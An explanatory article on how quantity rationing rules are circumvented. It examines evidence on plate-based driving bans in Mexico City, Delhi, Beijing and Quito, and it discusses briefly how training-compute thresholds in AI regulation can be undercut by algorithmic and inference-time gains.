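# How quantity rationing rules get circumvented, from driving bans to compute caps

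## What quantity rationing is, and the ways around it

Quantity rationing limits how much of something people may have or use by setting a number rather than a price. Examples include ration books, fishing quotas and annual ceilings on work visas. Many large cities also ration driving by banning each car from the road on certain days, according to the last digit of its number plate. Athens introduced such a ban in 1982, Santiago in 1986, Mexico City in 1989 and Beijing in 2008. In the 2020s governments began using quantities to regulate artificial intelligence. The United States restricts the AI chips that companies may sell abroad, and several legislatures use the amount of computation behind an AI model to decide which developers have extra duties to the public. Some researchers want to cap that computation for all developers.

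A limit of this kind gives people a reason to look for ways around it. Their success varies widely from rule to rule. Economists still dispute the most famous example, the second-car hypothesis, which holds that plate-based driving bans backfire because households buy another car with a different plate digit.

### Price and count

The usual economic case against rationing starts from the fact that a price deters the least valuable uses first. Suppose a driver makes one trip each weekday, and the five trips are worth $2, $3, $5, $9 and $20 to her. A charge of $2.50 a trip ends only the $2 trip. A ban on one fixed weekday also ends one trip, but it could be the $2 errand or the $20 hospital appointment. If the trips fall on random days, the ban destroys $7.80 of value on average, compared with $2 for the charge. She also pays $10 in charges for her four remaining trips, but the city can spend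 that money, whereas nobody receives the value of a cancelled trip.

Bogotá's odd-even ban barred most cars from the road at peak hours every other weekday. The city later began to sell exemptions, and from September 2021 drivers could buy them by the day. In *Pricing Congestion to Increase Traffic*, Montero, Sepúlveda and Basso (2025) estimate that the fee increased traffic but still left residents better off overall, because the trips it restored were worth more than the delay they caused.

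There is an old rejoinder: a price also favours whoever has money. The economist Martin Weitzman, in *Is the price system or rationing more effective in getting a commodity*, put the two arguments into one small model in 1977. Each person wants the quantity

x = A − Bλp + ε

of a scarce good, where p is its price, ε is how much more or less than average the person needs it, and λ is how much an extra dollar matters to that person (a great deal to the poor, little to the rich). A and B are constants. The ideal allocation gives each person the average share plus ε, which is what people would buy if all incomes were equal. Equal rations ignore ε, so their average squared error is the variance of needs, V(ε). A market price responds to need but lets income in as well, and its error is B²p²V(λ), with p now the price at which demand matches supply. The advantage of price over rationing is the difference:

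δ = V(ε) − B²p²V(λ)

Price therefore works better than equal rations when needs differ widely but incomes don't, and rations work better in the opposite case. The advantage of rations grows as the good becomes more expensive. Weitzman leaves out who gets the revenue, which he warns may matter more than anything in the formula. The model also overstates how well a driving ban would do, since a petrol ration at least lets people choose which trips to use it for.

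Uncertainty about costs and benefits is another reason to set a quantity rather than a price. *Prices vs. Quantities* (Weitzman, 1974) showed that if a regulator knew every cost and benefit, a well-chosen price and a well-chosen quantity would give the same result. A regulator who does not know them has to accept uncertainty about either the total quantity, by fixing the price, or the cost, by fixing the quantity. Weitzman's example is an emergency rescue that needs a certain number of flights. Ordering airlines to supply planes is inefficient, because some could do it far more cheaply than others, but naming a price and waiting to see how many planes turn up is worse, because too few means disaster. The same reasoning favours fixing the quantity wherever harm rises steeply past some point.

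Governments also have political reasons to ration driving rather than price it. Plate bans are common, but few cities charge for congestion (Montero and colleagues name London, Stockholm, Singapore, Milan, Gothenburg and, from 2025, New York).

### The counted unit

Every quantity rule needs a unit to count, such as a number plate, an account, a chip or a training run. This unit is rarely what the regulator cares about. A city with a driving ban wants cleaner air and emptier roads, but it counts plates because a police officer can read a plate but not measure a car's yearly emissions. In a similar example from Weitzman, the pollution that seeps into the ground from an open-pit mine is hard to record, but an inspector can check whether the mine has installed the required equipment.

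Because the counted unit is chosen for convenience, a rule can restrict things that do little harm and miss others that are harmful. A plate ban treats a car driven five kilometres a day the same as one driven a hundred and, unless there is an exemption, an old diesel the same as a new petrol car. AI rules have the same problem. Legislators worry about dangerous capabilities, such as skill at breaking into computer systems, but they count the computation used to train the model.

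### How people respond

Faced with a limit, people have six main courses open to them. A weekday driving ban supplies an everyday example of each.

- Acquire more counted units: buy a second car with a different plate digit.
- Move the use to a time or place outside the count: set off before the ban starts in the morning.
- Switch to an exempt substitute: take the motorcycle.
- Use someone else's allowance: borrow a brother's car, which may run that day.
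- Break the rule: drive anyway and hope that no officer notices.
- Comply: take the metro, or stay at home.

In *Driving Delhi?* (2016), Gabriel Kreindler measured several of these. Delhi ran two trials of about two weeks each, in January and April 2016. Between 8 am and 8 pm, cars with odd-numbered plates could not run on even dates, and cars with even-numbered plates could not run on odd dates. Kreindler recruited drivers at petrol stations and asked them by phone how they had travelled. Because chance largely decides whether a plate is odd or even, he could fairly compare the drivers restricted on a given day with the rest.

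The share of drivers who used their main car was 33 percentage points lower on restricted days. About 14 of those points were people who switched to other private vehicles (another car, a motorcycle, a taxi or an auto rickshaw), 10 or 11 were people who took public transport or car pools, and 8 to 10 were people who made no trip. Still, 18 per cent of drivers took the restricted car in January and 10 per cent in April, though some of them had left before eight and so broke no rule.

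More than two-fifths of the displaced drivers stayed in private vehicles, but the time lost to congestion still fell by 9 to 10 per cent. Kreindler distinguishes the claim that some people get around a rule from the much stronger claim that the rule therefore fails, a distinction that popular accounts of driving bans tend to miss. The Delhi trials were too short for many people to buy a car in response, so they did not test the second-car hypothesis.

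The six responses also differ in whether they are legal and whether they serve the rule's purpose. Avoidance means getting around the purpose by legal means, as the buyer of a second car does. Evasion means breaking the rule. Circumvention covers both. The commuter who takes the metro does neither. She has made an honest adjustment, which is the change in behaviour the city wanted.

Many cases don't fit neatly under one of these labels. Delhi's ban exempted motorcycles, as well as cars that run on compressed natural gas. A driver who switches to a natural-gas car because of the ban is using the exemption as intended. A driver who switches to a motorcycle takes up less road, but Kreindler could not tell how the switch affected pollution. Borrowing an allowance is also hard to classify. Weitzman notes that legal resale benefits both buyer and seller, though the good may not reach those who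 need it most. The same exchange is evasion if the rule forbids resale. Because motives are hard to observe, a more useful test is whether the harm the rule was meant to reduce fell along with the quantity it limits.

### Compute as a counted unit

Compute, short for computing power, is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are arithmetic operations on numbers with decimals. Training compute is the total FLOP used to produce an AI model by having it learn from data. Inference compute is the FLOP used each time someone runs the finished model. FLOPS, or FLOP/s, measures speed in operations per second.

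One NVIDIA A100, a chip widely used for AI in the early 2020s, performs up to 312 trillion floating-point operations (FLOP) a second, or about 1.9 × 10²⁰ in a week (Heim and Koessler, *Training Compute Thresholds*, 2024). At that rate, 10,000 A100s would need a year to reach 10²⁶ FLOP, a figure that appears in several laws. Heim and Koessler estimate, on optimistic assumptions, that renting enough newer chips for a training run of that size would have cost roughly $70 million in 2024.

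Governments single out compute because the other ingredients of AI, data and algorithms, are information that anyone can copy. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) names four properties that set compute apart. It is detectable, since large training runs take thousands of chips and a lot of electricity. It is excludable, since a seller can refuse to hand over a physical chip, and it is quantifiable. Finally, a handful of companies dominate key steps in making the chips, so regulators have few companies to monitor.

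The weak point is the link between FLOP and danger. More training compute tends to lower a model's error in predicting text, which tends to make the model more capable, and more capable models tend to be riskier. Each step holds only loosely, and Heim and Koessler call training compute a "very crude proxy for risk". They still consider it hard to game, because a developer who simply trains with less compute gets a weaker model. Better algorithms deliver the same ability for fewer FLOP, but they class this as natural progress, not circumvention, and expected it to loosen the link gradually.

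That is a fair description of motive, but a capable model below the line poses the same problem for a regulator however it came to be there. By late 2026 this was no longer hypothetical. On 4 December, Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, disclosed that most of the Claude models it released that year, including some that pushed the frontier of AI capability, took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, according to *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology outlet IT之家. McCandlish credited much of the recent progress to algorithms. Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, on the forum LessWrong, pointed out that the word "most" leaves room for Anthropic's largest models to have used more.

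Inference compute widens the gap further. A model that works longer on a problem, or tries many answers and combines the best, can match a larger model that answers at once. Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model capability gains*, cite a small open model, Qwen3-4B, which performed about as well as OpenAI's larger o3-mini once researchers had it generate and merge many attempts. They add that this substitution works only within limits. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, suggests that a capability requiring 10²⁶ training FLOP in a model that answers in one pass might require only 10²⁴ in a model that uses more compute at inference. The figures are illustrative, but even a tenfold reduction would lower the training compute from 10²⁶ FLOP to 10²⁵.

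Two kinds of rule use these counts. A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which legal duties apply; it does not forbid larger runs. A compute cap is an amount that may not be exceeded. Most AI laws in force that count compute use thresholds. The most demanding duties apply above 10²⁵ FLOP in the European Union and above 10²⁶ in California and New York (Rijo 2026, *Explaining frontier model*). A developer above the European threshold must notify regulators, test the model, reduce serious risks, report incidents and secure its systems, but may still carry out a training run ten times larger. The European Commission also uses 10²³ FLOP as part of its test for whether a model counts as general-purpose. Ansari compared the EU's rule with a US executive order, since revoked, and Britain's emerging code, and found that all three use training compute and none attaches a duty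 to inference.

Most compute caps are still only proposals. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes a FLOP limit at which training would have to pause, and Sastry and colleagues discuss physically enforcing a cap by limiting how many chips can be networked together. Crossing a threshold takes staff time and some disclosure, but a cap can stop a developer from building the model at all, so developers who put up with a threshold might work hard to get around a cap set at the same number.

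### Two ways to measure a rule's effect

Much of the evidence on rationing comes from two research designs. One is regression discontinuity, which looks for a jump in an outcome on the date a rule starts or ends, after allowing for the trend on either side. If nothing else changed abruptly on that date, the jump is the effect of the rule. Some of the clearest evidence of this kind comes from Delhi, where travel times rose on the first weekday after each trial ended and mostly stayed up for the next two weeks.

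The design works much worse with coarse data. Davis's 2008 study of Mexico City used yearly figures and found that vehicle registrations jumped by 0.19 log points, about 21 per cent, when the driving ban began. Kreindler ran the same calculation on Mexico's GDP and got 0.17. Since a driving ban in one city cannot have raised national income by almost a fifth, the method probably measured the economy's recovery in both cases.

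A difference-in-differences study takes the change in a place that adopted a rule and subtracts the change over the same period in a similar place that did not. The estimate is right only if both places would have changed by the same amount without the rule. Montero and colleagues used this design to separate the effect of Bogotá's exemption fee from the return of traffic after the pandemic. They compared Bogotá with Medellín, Colombia's second city, using speed records from the navigation app Waze, and found that the fee slowed Bogotá's peak traffic by about 5 per cent.

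However, Medellín brought back its own driving ban in the same month, covering 10 per cent of cars all day instead of 40 per cent at peak hours, as before. If the looser ban slowed Medellín's rush hour too, the true effect in Bogotá was larger than 5 per cent.

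## Mexico City's weekday driving ban and the second car

The second-car hypothesis comes from Mexico City. In November 1989, after record levels of ozone and other pollutants, the city government introduced Hoy No Circula ("today it doesn't run"), which bans each car from the road one weekday a week. Cars with plates ending in 5 or 6, for example, cannot be driven on Mondays. The ban runs from five in the morning until ten at night and covers the city and the surrounding municipalities of the State of Mexico. At the start it applied to 2.3 million vehicles, or 460,000 each weekday, and taxis were exempt.

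The city had good reason to target vehicles. It lies in a high basin, where mountains on three sides trap polluted air. Vehicles produced 81 per cent of its nitrogen oxides, according to *Driving Restriction and Air Quality in Mexico City*, an article in Resources, and between 1986 and 2005 ozone exceeded the World Health Organization's guideline 92 per cent of the time. Public transport was cheap and widely available, though slow and crowded, and officials hoped that drivers would use it on the day they were barred from driving.

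The government later changed the rule. By 1997 it exempted cars with catalytic converters, which clean exhaust gases. In 1999 it exempted all cars less than two years old, and cars aged two to nine that passed an emissions test. A numbered sticker on each car shows which restrictions apply. In July 2008 the city extended the ban to Saturdays. Even with Saturdays included, the 2017 rule was much narrower than the 1990 rule, so a finding about one version may not hold for the other.

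### Counting car-days

Before the ban, a household with one car could drive it on all five weekdays. Afterwards it could drive on only four. If the household buys a second car with a different barred day, it can use each car on four weekdays, for a total of eight permitted car-days a week. It can use both cars on three weekdays and one car on each of the other two. The household wanted to recover only one day of driving, but it had to buy a whole car to do so. Once it owns the second car, it can also use it on other weekdays and at weekends, and each extra trip costs little more than the petrol.

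Whether this makes the ban counterproductive depends on how many households buy a second car and how much they then drive. Suppose every household has one car and uses it on all five weekdays. If a quarter of households buy a second car and use all eight permitted car-days, while the rest drop to four, the average returns to five. If the buyers use only six of their eight days, half of all households would have to buy a second car to bring the average back to five. If the buyers only replace the lost day, weekday driving cannot rise above its old level, however many households buy.

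Pollution could rise sooner, because a car bought for one day a week is likely to be old. If the second car emits twice as much per day as the first, and its owners drive it every day the ban allows, emissions return to their original level when one household in eight buys a second car.

Many cars don't go out every weekday. A household that drives on two or three weekdays can comply with the ban by moving its shopping from the barred Monday to Tuesday. It then drives as much as before and has no reason to buy another car. A ban of one day in five can therefore fail to reduce driving even if nobody buys a second car.

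### The petrol forecast

In *Rationing Can Backfire* (1997), the economists Eskeland and Feyzioglu set out the standard form of the hypothesis. They argued that under the ban a car is in effect a driving permit, so a household that wants to drive more can buy another car. To see whether total driving had risen, they fitted a model to the city's petrol consumption before the ban and used it to forecast consumption afterwards. Actual consumption was significantly higher than forecast. They attributed the difference mainly to additional cars, and suggested that greater use of old cars, congestion and extra weekend driving might also have contributed.

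The accuracy of such a forecast depends on how well it accounts for everything else that changed. When the ban began, Mexico was coming out of a recession that had lasted nearly a decade and had almost certainly held down both car purchases and driving. Guerra and Reyes (2021), in *Who drives, where, and when?*, a review of the research on driving bans, point out that the petrol model's only control for the economy was the number of international phone calls made each quarter. If phone calls tracked household incomes poorly, the model's estimate of the ban's effect would have included part of the effect of the recovery.

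Eskeland and Feyzioglu also modelled car ownership household by household, but the result went against their argument. In the model, some households would buy a second car to get around the ban, but somewhat more would get rid of one. A car that must stay at home one weekday in five is worth less to its owner, and some owners will no longer find it worth keeping. In a later survey, Allen Blackman and colleagues asked drivers what they would pay to escape the ban, and put the loss at about $130 per car per year.

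Eskeland and Feyzioglu estimated that about 8 per cent of car-owning households would sell a car. In the arithmetic above, if 8 per cent of households gave up their only car, weekday driving would rise only if more than a third of households, rather than more than a quarter, bought and fully used a second car.

The two economists set this prediction aside because used-car sales in the city had risen and "most observers believe that the opposite occurred". Kreindler, who reviewed the same model, also noted that it could not reproduce a large effect. The household model is the part of the 1997 paper most directly relevant to second cars, and it does not support the hypothesis.

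### Monitors, metro and registrations

In *The Effect of Driving Restrictions on Air Quality in Mexico City* (2008), the economist Lucas Davis used hourly readings from the city's monitoring stations to test whether pollution changed abruptly when the ban began. He found no improvement in any pollutant in any version of the analysis. Weekday pollution did not change, while weekend and late-night pollution rose relative to it, which is consistent with drivers moving trips outside the restricted hours.

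Davis then checked whether drivers had switched to other transport and found that metro use had not risen. Some drivers probably took taxis, since the city had more than 100,000, about one for every 100 residents, compared with one for every 600 in New York. According to Resources, most were Volkswagen Beetles, among the dirtiest vehicles on the road, so taking one instead of the family car did not reduce pollution.

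Petrol sales showed only a small and statistically insignificant change. That is hard to reconcile with the 1997 result, from the same city and the same years. If many families had bought second cars and driven more, they would have needed more petrol.

This left vehicle registrations as the main evidence for second cars. Davis used the 21 per cent jump in registrations to explain why the air had not improved, since it suggested that households had added cars, many of them used and high-emitting. The size of the jump fits that explanation well. With 21 per cent more cars, each allowed out on four weekdays in five, the city would have had 97 per cent of its earlier permitted car-days. The extra cars would have offset nearly all of the ban's effect on emissions, or more than all of it if they polluted enough. But the explanation depends on the ban having caused the jump, which is less certain.

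In 2013 Francisco Gallego, Juan-Pablo Montero and Christian Salas found that air quality improved soon after transport policies took effect in Mexico City and Santiago but worsened within a year. In Mexico City, pollution may have been higher 12 to 24 months after the ban began than before it. Second cars would produce this pattern, because drivers can leave a car at home immediately but may need months to find and pay for another. An economic recovery would also produce it. The study compared municipalities in Chile but had no comparison group in Mexico. A regression discontinuity becomes less reliable further from the date of the change, so by the second year it can't separate the ban's effect from anything else that was raising car use.

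### The Saturday extension

The ban's extension to Saturdays on 5 July 2008, which kept most restricted cars off the road one Saturday a month, provided a cleaner test. An analysis made for the city beforehand predicted that vehicles would emit 17 per cent less carbon monoxide on Saturdays and 16 per cent less of both nitrogen oxides and large particulates. *Saturday Driving Restrictions Fail to Improve Air Quality in Mexico City* (Davis, 2017) compared Saturday readings for eight pollutants before and after the extension, allowing for weather and season.

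Across the eight pollutants, the average estimated change was +0.5 per cent, with a standard error of 1.6. Only carbon monoxide fell by a statistically significant amount, 2.8 per cent. Vehicles produce 99 per cent of the city's carbon monoxide, so the forecast implied that its concentration in the air would fall by about 17 per cent. The estimate is precise enough to rule out a fall close to that size.

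Ridership records showed no detectable shift by drivers to buses or light rail. As far as Davis could tell from Saturday visits to the zoo and the anthropology museum, drivers had not stayed at home either. Davis thinks they got lifts from relatives and friends or took taxis. At an estimated $2 to $7.50 per car for each barred day, the extension cost drivers between $72 million and $270 million a year. A 10% cut in Saturday particulates and ozone would have been worth about $150 million, but no such cut occurred.

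This is better evidence than the registration figures, because the data are daily and the effect that officials had predicted was large. It does not bear much on second cars, however. Hardly anyone would buy a car to recover twelve Saturdays a year. The 2017 paper repeats the claim that drivers buy additional cars in response to such bans, but it cites earlier studies for this, including the 1997 and 2008 papers, and doesn't test it again. (Guerra and Reyes write that the paper makes no mention of second-car purchases, which is a mistake.)

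### The same jump without a ban

By 2020 the hypothesis that driving bans lead households to buy more cars had spread far beyond Mexico. Guerra and Reyes found 145 peer-reviewed papers that mentioned it, most of them as an established fact. One was about public warnings for Valley Fever, a fungal lung disease in California. Several cited a newspaper article as evidence. Only nine papers had tested the hypothesis, usually in an appendix or as a side question, and three of the nine concerned Mexico City. Guerra co-wrote one of those three, so the review partly assesses rival studies.

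Guerra and Reyes reran Davis's model on the official registration figures for Mexico City and for places with no ban. The table shows the estimated jump in each place on the date Mexico City's ban began.

| Place | Covered by the ban? | Jump (log points) | Standard error | Bootstrapped standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mexico City | Yes | 0.198 | 0.097 | 0.147 |
| State of Mexico | In large part | 0.220 | 0.225 | 0.986 |
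| Aguascalientes | No | 0.186 | 0.063 | 0.186 |
| Querétaro | No | 0.166 | 0.088 | 0.146 |
| Puebla | No | 0.160 | 0.105 | 0.160 |
| Mexico as a whole | Mostly not | 0.164 | 0.035 | 0.131 |

Registrations in Aguascalientes, where drivers could use their cars every day, jumped by about 20 per cent, almost as much as in the capital. Registrations in the whole country rose by about 18 per cent, so the increase around 1990 was nationwide. This fits the similar jump that Kreindler found in GDP, which had a 91 per cent correlation with yearly registrations (both in logs).

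The original estimate has other weaknesses. It fits a curve with up to four turning points to 30 yearly figures, so the estimated jump depends heavily on how the curve bends near 1989. Growth in registrations began to speed up in 1986, three years before the ban. The period also includes the exemption for catalytic converters, which gave people a separate reason to buy a car.

The 2008 paper describes the jump as significant at the 1 per cent level, but the jump's standard error suggests 10 per cent, and Guerra and Reyes suspect a misprint. When they used an equal number of years before and after the ban, the jump in Mexico City was not significant even at 10 per cent. The last column of the table comes from bootstrapping, which repeats the estimate on thousands of random resamples of the data to see how much it varies. By that measure, none of the jumps in the six places is distinguishable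 from zero.

In a rough difference-in-differences, subtracting the national jump from the one in Mexico City leaves 0.034 log points, or about 3.5 per cent. Subtracting the jump in Aguascalientes instead leaves about 1 per cent. The standard errors are so large that the true effect of the ban could be zero, but it could also be 10 per cent or more.

These numbers cannot establish Guerra and Reyes's conclusion that the rise in Mexico City had nothing to do with the ban. They also write that registrations do not appear to have risen in the State of Mexico, much of which the ban covered. But their estimate for that state is the highest of the six, and it is too imprecise to show whether registrations rose. The safer conclusion is that the registration data can neither support nor refute the second-car hypothesis.

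### Getting by with one car

Household surveys offer a more direct test. In 2017 Guerra and Adam Millard-Ball compared households whose car fell under the ban with similar households whose car was about as old but probably exempt. The restricted households did not own more second cars, as they would have if the ban had made people buy them. Vehicle registrations in the metropolitan area had also grown no faster than in the rest of Mexico. Only 1.2 per cent of households owned two cars that were both likely to be under the ban. Since roughly four households in ten own a car, that is about 3 per cent of car-owning households, including some that would have had two cars anyway.

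These figures also have limits. They come from a time when a family that wanted to drive every day could buy an exempt car, which was a better option than an old second car. That option did not exist in the early 1990s. Richer households are also more likely to own both an exempt car and a second car. Unless the comparison fully adjusted for income, this would raise the number of second cars in the exempt group and could hide some that the restricted group bought because of the ban.

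In the same survey, households whose only car was restricted drove about as much as those whose only car was probably exempt. The ban had barely changed how much the restricted households drove, even though hardly any of them had bought another car to get around it.

One reason is that most restricted cars are driven on only two or three weekdays, so their owners can easily rearrange trips. In the city's 2017 travel survey, Guerra and Reyes found that only 53 per cent of households with a single, restricted car reported any driving trip. In interviews, owners of such cars said they drove to visit relatives or do a large weekend shop, and took the bus to work. One factory worker said the Saturday ban made no difference because the family could shop for food on Sunday.

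The ban is harder on people who depend on their cars. One man who shared a car with his boss left for their repair shop at 3:30 a.m. on days when the car was banned and started home after 10 p.m.

Cheating is another reason. Nearly everyone Guerra and Reyes interviewed talked about it at length. Drivers kept to side streets with few police. If an officer stopped them, they talked their way out of the fine or paid a smaller bribe. Some people bribed technicians to pass their cars in emissions tests, and some swapped number plates. In the travel survey, about 5 per cent of Saturday car trips were in vehicles with the "2" sticker, even though that sticker by then barred a car from the road every Saturday. The true share is probably higher, because the figure includes only trips that people were willing to report to a government survey.

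Davis holds that compliance is almost universal. Police are numerous in Mexico City, they impound an offender's car for 48 hours on top of a heavy fine, and a driver might have to bribe several officers to complete one short trip. Both accounts may be right about different places. Police concentrate on the main roads and the centre, while the 25 drivers interviewed and the 12 in a focus group came from less central neighbourhoods, some of them more than 40 kilometres out. Such a small group can show how people cheat but not how often they do so across the city. (Researchers have found widespread violations in Beijing as well.)

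Guerra and Reyes used 31,167 weekday car trips from the travel survey to estimate that 69 per cent of private cars on the road during restricted hours in 2017 were exempt. The other 31 per cent were the four-fifths of restricted cars that could legally run that day. The fifth banned that day would have increased the number of restricted cars on the road by a quarter, adding about 8 per cent to traffic. That is the most the ban could have kept off the road if everyone had obeyed it and nobody had moved a trip.

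If vehicles produce about half of local pollution, the ban can reduce that pollution by at most 4 per cent. This estimate assumes that all cars pollute equally. The restricted cars are older, so the true maximum may be somewhat higher, but it would still be far below the 20 per cent that people tend to expect from a ban on one car in five.

A household that buys a cleaner, exempt car to escape the ban does what the government intended, but it may then drive more. Exempt cars fill the central districts at rush hour and belong mostly to wealthier households, which drive the most. Guerra and Reyes could not say whether cleaner engines outweighed the extra driving. The exemption undermines the ban as a measure against congestion. Drivers in the focus group resented the exemption, and one said that wealthier families "pay their permits to pollute the air". Some used the exemption to justify their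 own cheating.

From 1989 until the mid-1990s, the ban had no exemptions and kept about a fifth of private cars off the road each weekday, yet Davis found no improvement in air quality. Exemptions therefore can't explain why the ban failed in those years. Rescheduled trips, cheating, taxis and second cars could all have contributed, but a household survey taken after the exemptions began can't show how much each contributed in the early years.

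### How much of the claim survives

Some people bought second cars because of the ban. One small-business owner told Guerra and Reyes about paying 20,000 pesos, about $1,000, for a second car and alternating between the two. Fewer than 5 per cent of the drivers who had to leave their cars at home acquired another car, according to figures that the travel website Mexperience attributes to the Mario Molina Center, an environmental think tank that advised the city on revising the rules. Most (64 per cent) used public transport, while 14 per cent stayed at home and 8 per cent took taxis.

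This number is second-hand, with no explanation of how the centre calculated it, and the share using public transport looks high given that ridership records show no increase. But it suggests that buying a car is one of the less common responses. If 5 per cent of the households in the earlier arithmetic bought a second car and used all eight car-days, average weekday driving would still fall from 5 car-days to 4.2.

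The larger claim, that the ban filled the city with extra cars, may be true to a small degree, but the registration figures that once seemed to prove it show nearly the same rise in states without a ban. The claim that these cars made the ban backfire has the least support. It depends on a petrol forecast that was made during an economic recovery and that Davis could not confirm with sales data, and on more car purchases than Eskeland and Feyzioglu's own model predicted. The plainer finding that the ban brought no lasting improvement in air quality is well supported. The second car became the standard explanation for that failure, although it was never shown to be the main cause.

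The remedy depends on why the ban falls short. If the main reason were that drivers switch to second cars, the city could stop them by giving both of a household's cars the same barred day. Guerra and Reyes expect a change aimed at second cars to achieve little. If the main reason is that most restricted cars aren't needed every weekday, a ban has to take away more days than their owners can easily do without. An odd-even rule like Delhi's removes two or three weekdays, so it would affect many drivers whom Mexico City's rule barely inconveniences. It would also make a second car more useful, so a city that kept such a rule for years would be a better place than Mexico City to look for drivers using second cars to get around a ban.

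Mexico City is also a poor guide to driving bans in general. Guerra and Reyes collected 40 studies of such bans' effects on pollution or congestion. Twenty found a reduction, nine found no effect or an increase, and eleven had mixed results. This count gives a few days of roadside readings the same weight as years of monitoring data. Of the five studies that covered Mexico City, four found no benefit and the other, by Gallego and colleagues, found one that did not last. By contrast, most of the studies of Beijing found that its ban worked. Guerra and Reyes saw no sign that stronger research designs tended to produce either answer, so much of the disagreement probably reflects real differences between the cities and their rules.

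## Beijing and Quito: the same kind of ban, differently enforced

Beijing introduced its driving ban for the 2008 Olympics. From 20 July to 20 September, cars were banned on alternate days, under the odd-even system that Delhi later tried, at all hours except midnight to 3 am. The city also opened three subway lines the day before the ban began, and during the Games it closed factories and sent migrant workers home, so the ban was only one possible reason for cleaner air that summer. On 11 October, a milder rule began to keep each car off the roads inside the Fifth Ring Road one weekday a week. From April 2009, it applied from 7 am to 8 pm.

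Each weekday the milder rule applied to plates ending in either of two digits, which were always paired the same way (1 and 6, 2 and 7, and so on). Each pair's weekday changed every month at first, and later every 13 weeks. Carrillo, Malik and Yoo (2013), in *Driving Restrictions That Work?*, describe this rotation as an attempt to discourage people from buying extra cars. It can't have done much, because the pairs never changed. A household with one plate ending in 1 and another ending in 2 could always drive one of its cars.

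Quito, the capital of Ecuador, began a similar programme, Pico y Placa ("peak and plate"), on 3 May 2010. It also barred each vehicle on one weekday a week, but only in the central part of the city during rush hour (7:00 to 9:30 am and 4:00 to 7:30 pm). The ban covered motorcycles as well as cars and exempted taxis, buses and heavy lorries. The city opened free car parks at the edge of the zone, where drivers could change to public transport.

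The penalties differed far more than the rules did. Quito impounded an offender's vehicle for one to five days and fined the offender between a third of the monthly minimum wage and the full monthly wage. In 2010, Beijing fined offenders 100 yuan, at most once a day.

| | Beijing, 2010 | Quito, 2012 | Mexico City |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barred hours per car per week | 13 | 6 | 17 |
| Area | Inside the Fifth Ring Road | Central zone | City and surrounding municipalities |
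| Fine | About $15 | $97 to $292 | Heavy |
| Vehicle impounded | No | 1 to 5 days | 2 days |

### Days when the ban covers the number 4

Many Chinese drivers avoid plates ending in 4, because the word for four sounds like the word for death. Only 1 to 3 per cent of Beijing's cars have such plates, rather than the 10 per cent expected if drivers had no preference. The ban therefore keeps about 14 per cent of cars off the road on days when it covers plates ending in 4 or 9, compared with 20 to 22 per cent on other weekdays.

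This accident created a natural experiment, a situation in which chance or habit divides cases into groups almost as well as a researcher could. The city rotates the banned digits on a schedule set in advance, so "4" days fall on every weekday in turn. In *How Does a Driving Restriction Affect Transportation Patterns?*, Yang, Lu and Qin (2016) checked that the weather was no different on those days. Any difference in traffic should then come from the extra cars.

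Yang and colleagues used data from 2009 to 2014 and a congestion index that runs from 0 to 10. Each additional percentage point of cars allowed on the road raised the index by 0.11 in the morning rush hour and 0.19 in the evening. On days when plates ending in 4 are banned, the share of cars allowed is about seven points higher than on other days, which would add 1.3 to an evening average of 6.1, or about a fifth.

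Zhong, Cao and Wang (2017), in *Traffic congestion, ambient air pollution and health*, found much the same, with congestion 22 per cent higher and nitrogen dioxide 12 per cent higher on "4" days. Ambulance calls rose by 12 per cent for fever and 3 per cent for heart symptoms, but not for injuries. Dirty air doesn't cause injuries, so a rise in those calls would have suggested that something else about "4" days was increasing calls.

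But the nitrogen dioxide figure looks high. About 9 per cent more cars may drive on a "4" day than on another weekday. According to *Truth behind Chinese Superstition*, another study that uses the number 4, traffic causes 42 per cent of Beijing's nitrogen dioxide. If emissions rose in proportion to the number of cars, nitrogen dioxide would increase by about 4 per cent. Engines idling in traffic jams could account for some of the rest.

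In *Restricting driving for better traffic and clearer skies*, Sun, Zheng and Wang found heavier traffic on "4" days but no matching change in PM10 (airborne particles less than 10 micrometres across), although traffic causes about half of PM10 too. The evidence that the ban eases congestion is therefore stronger than the evidence that it cleans the air.

Yang and colleagues found no sign in hourly data for 2013 that drivers moved their trips to the hours just outside the ban. On days when the ban covered more cars, traffic was lighter from 7 am until about 10 pm, two hours after the ban ended, and no heavier at other times.

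Few of the drivers took public transport. Yang and colleagues estimated that additional bus and rail trips amounted to less than 13 per cent of the journeys people would normally have made in the barred cars, and taxi trips to about 9 per cent. The remaining three-quarters or more must include cancelled and rescheduled trips, lifts, bicycle rides and journeys by drivers who ignored the ban. Gu, Deakin and Long (2017), in *The effects of driving restrictions on travel behavior evidence from Beijing*, also found that people who don't drive make fewer trips on "4" days, presumably because congestion is worse.

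Comparing days when plates ending in 4 are barred with other days doesn't measure the ban's full effect, because some cars are barred on both kinds of day. Yang and colleagues extrapolate from a difference of seven percentage points in the share of cars barred to the full 20 per cent. They conclude that the ban shortens a morning rush-hour journey by 34 per cent of the time it would take on clear roads, and an evening one by 57 per cent. This assumes that the first cars removed make as much difference as the last.

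The method would also miss most of the effect of second cars. A car that a family buys because of the ban adds to traffic on "4" days and other days alike, so it largely drops out of the comparison. But the results show that many drivers obey, since a ban that everyone ignored would make no difference on any day.

### How much the ban cleaned the air

*The Effect of Beijing's Driving Restrictions on Pollution and Economic Activity* (Viard and Fu, 2013) estimates the total effect on pollution using a regression discontinuity design with daily readings from 2007 to 2009. Beijing's air pollution index, which mostly reflects PM10, fell by 20 per cent under the alternate-day ban and by 9 per cent under the one-day ban. The published version (Viard and Fu, 2015) puts the effect of the one-day ban at 21 per cent.

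The higher figure is hard to accept. Vehicles produce about half of Beijing's PM10, so taking a fifth of them off the road should reduce it by about 10 per cent, as Viard and Fu calculated in 2013. Smoother traffic could add to that, since cars pollute more in slow traffic, but it would have to double the reduction to reach the higher figure. The estimate is also fragile. In the 2013 version of the paper, it grows when the model allows for a trend over time, because the trend is hard to separate from the ban's effect.

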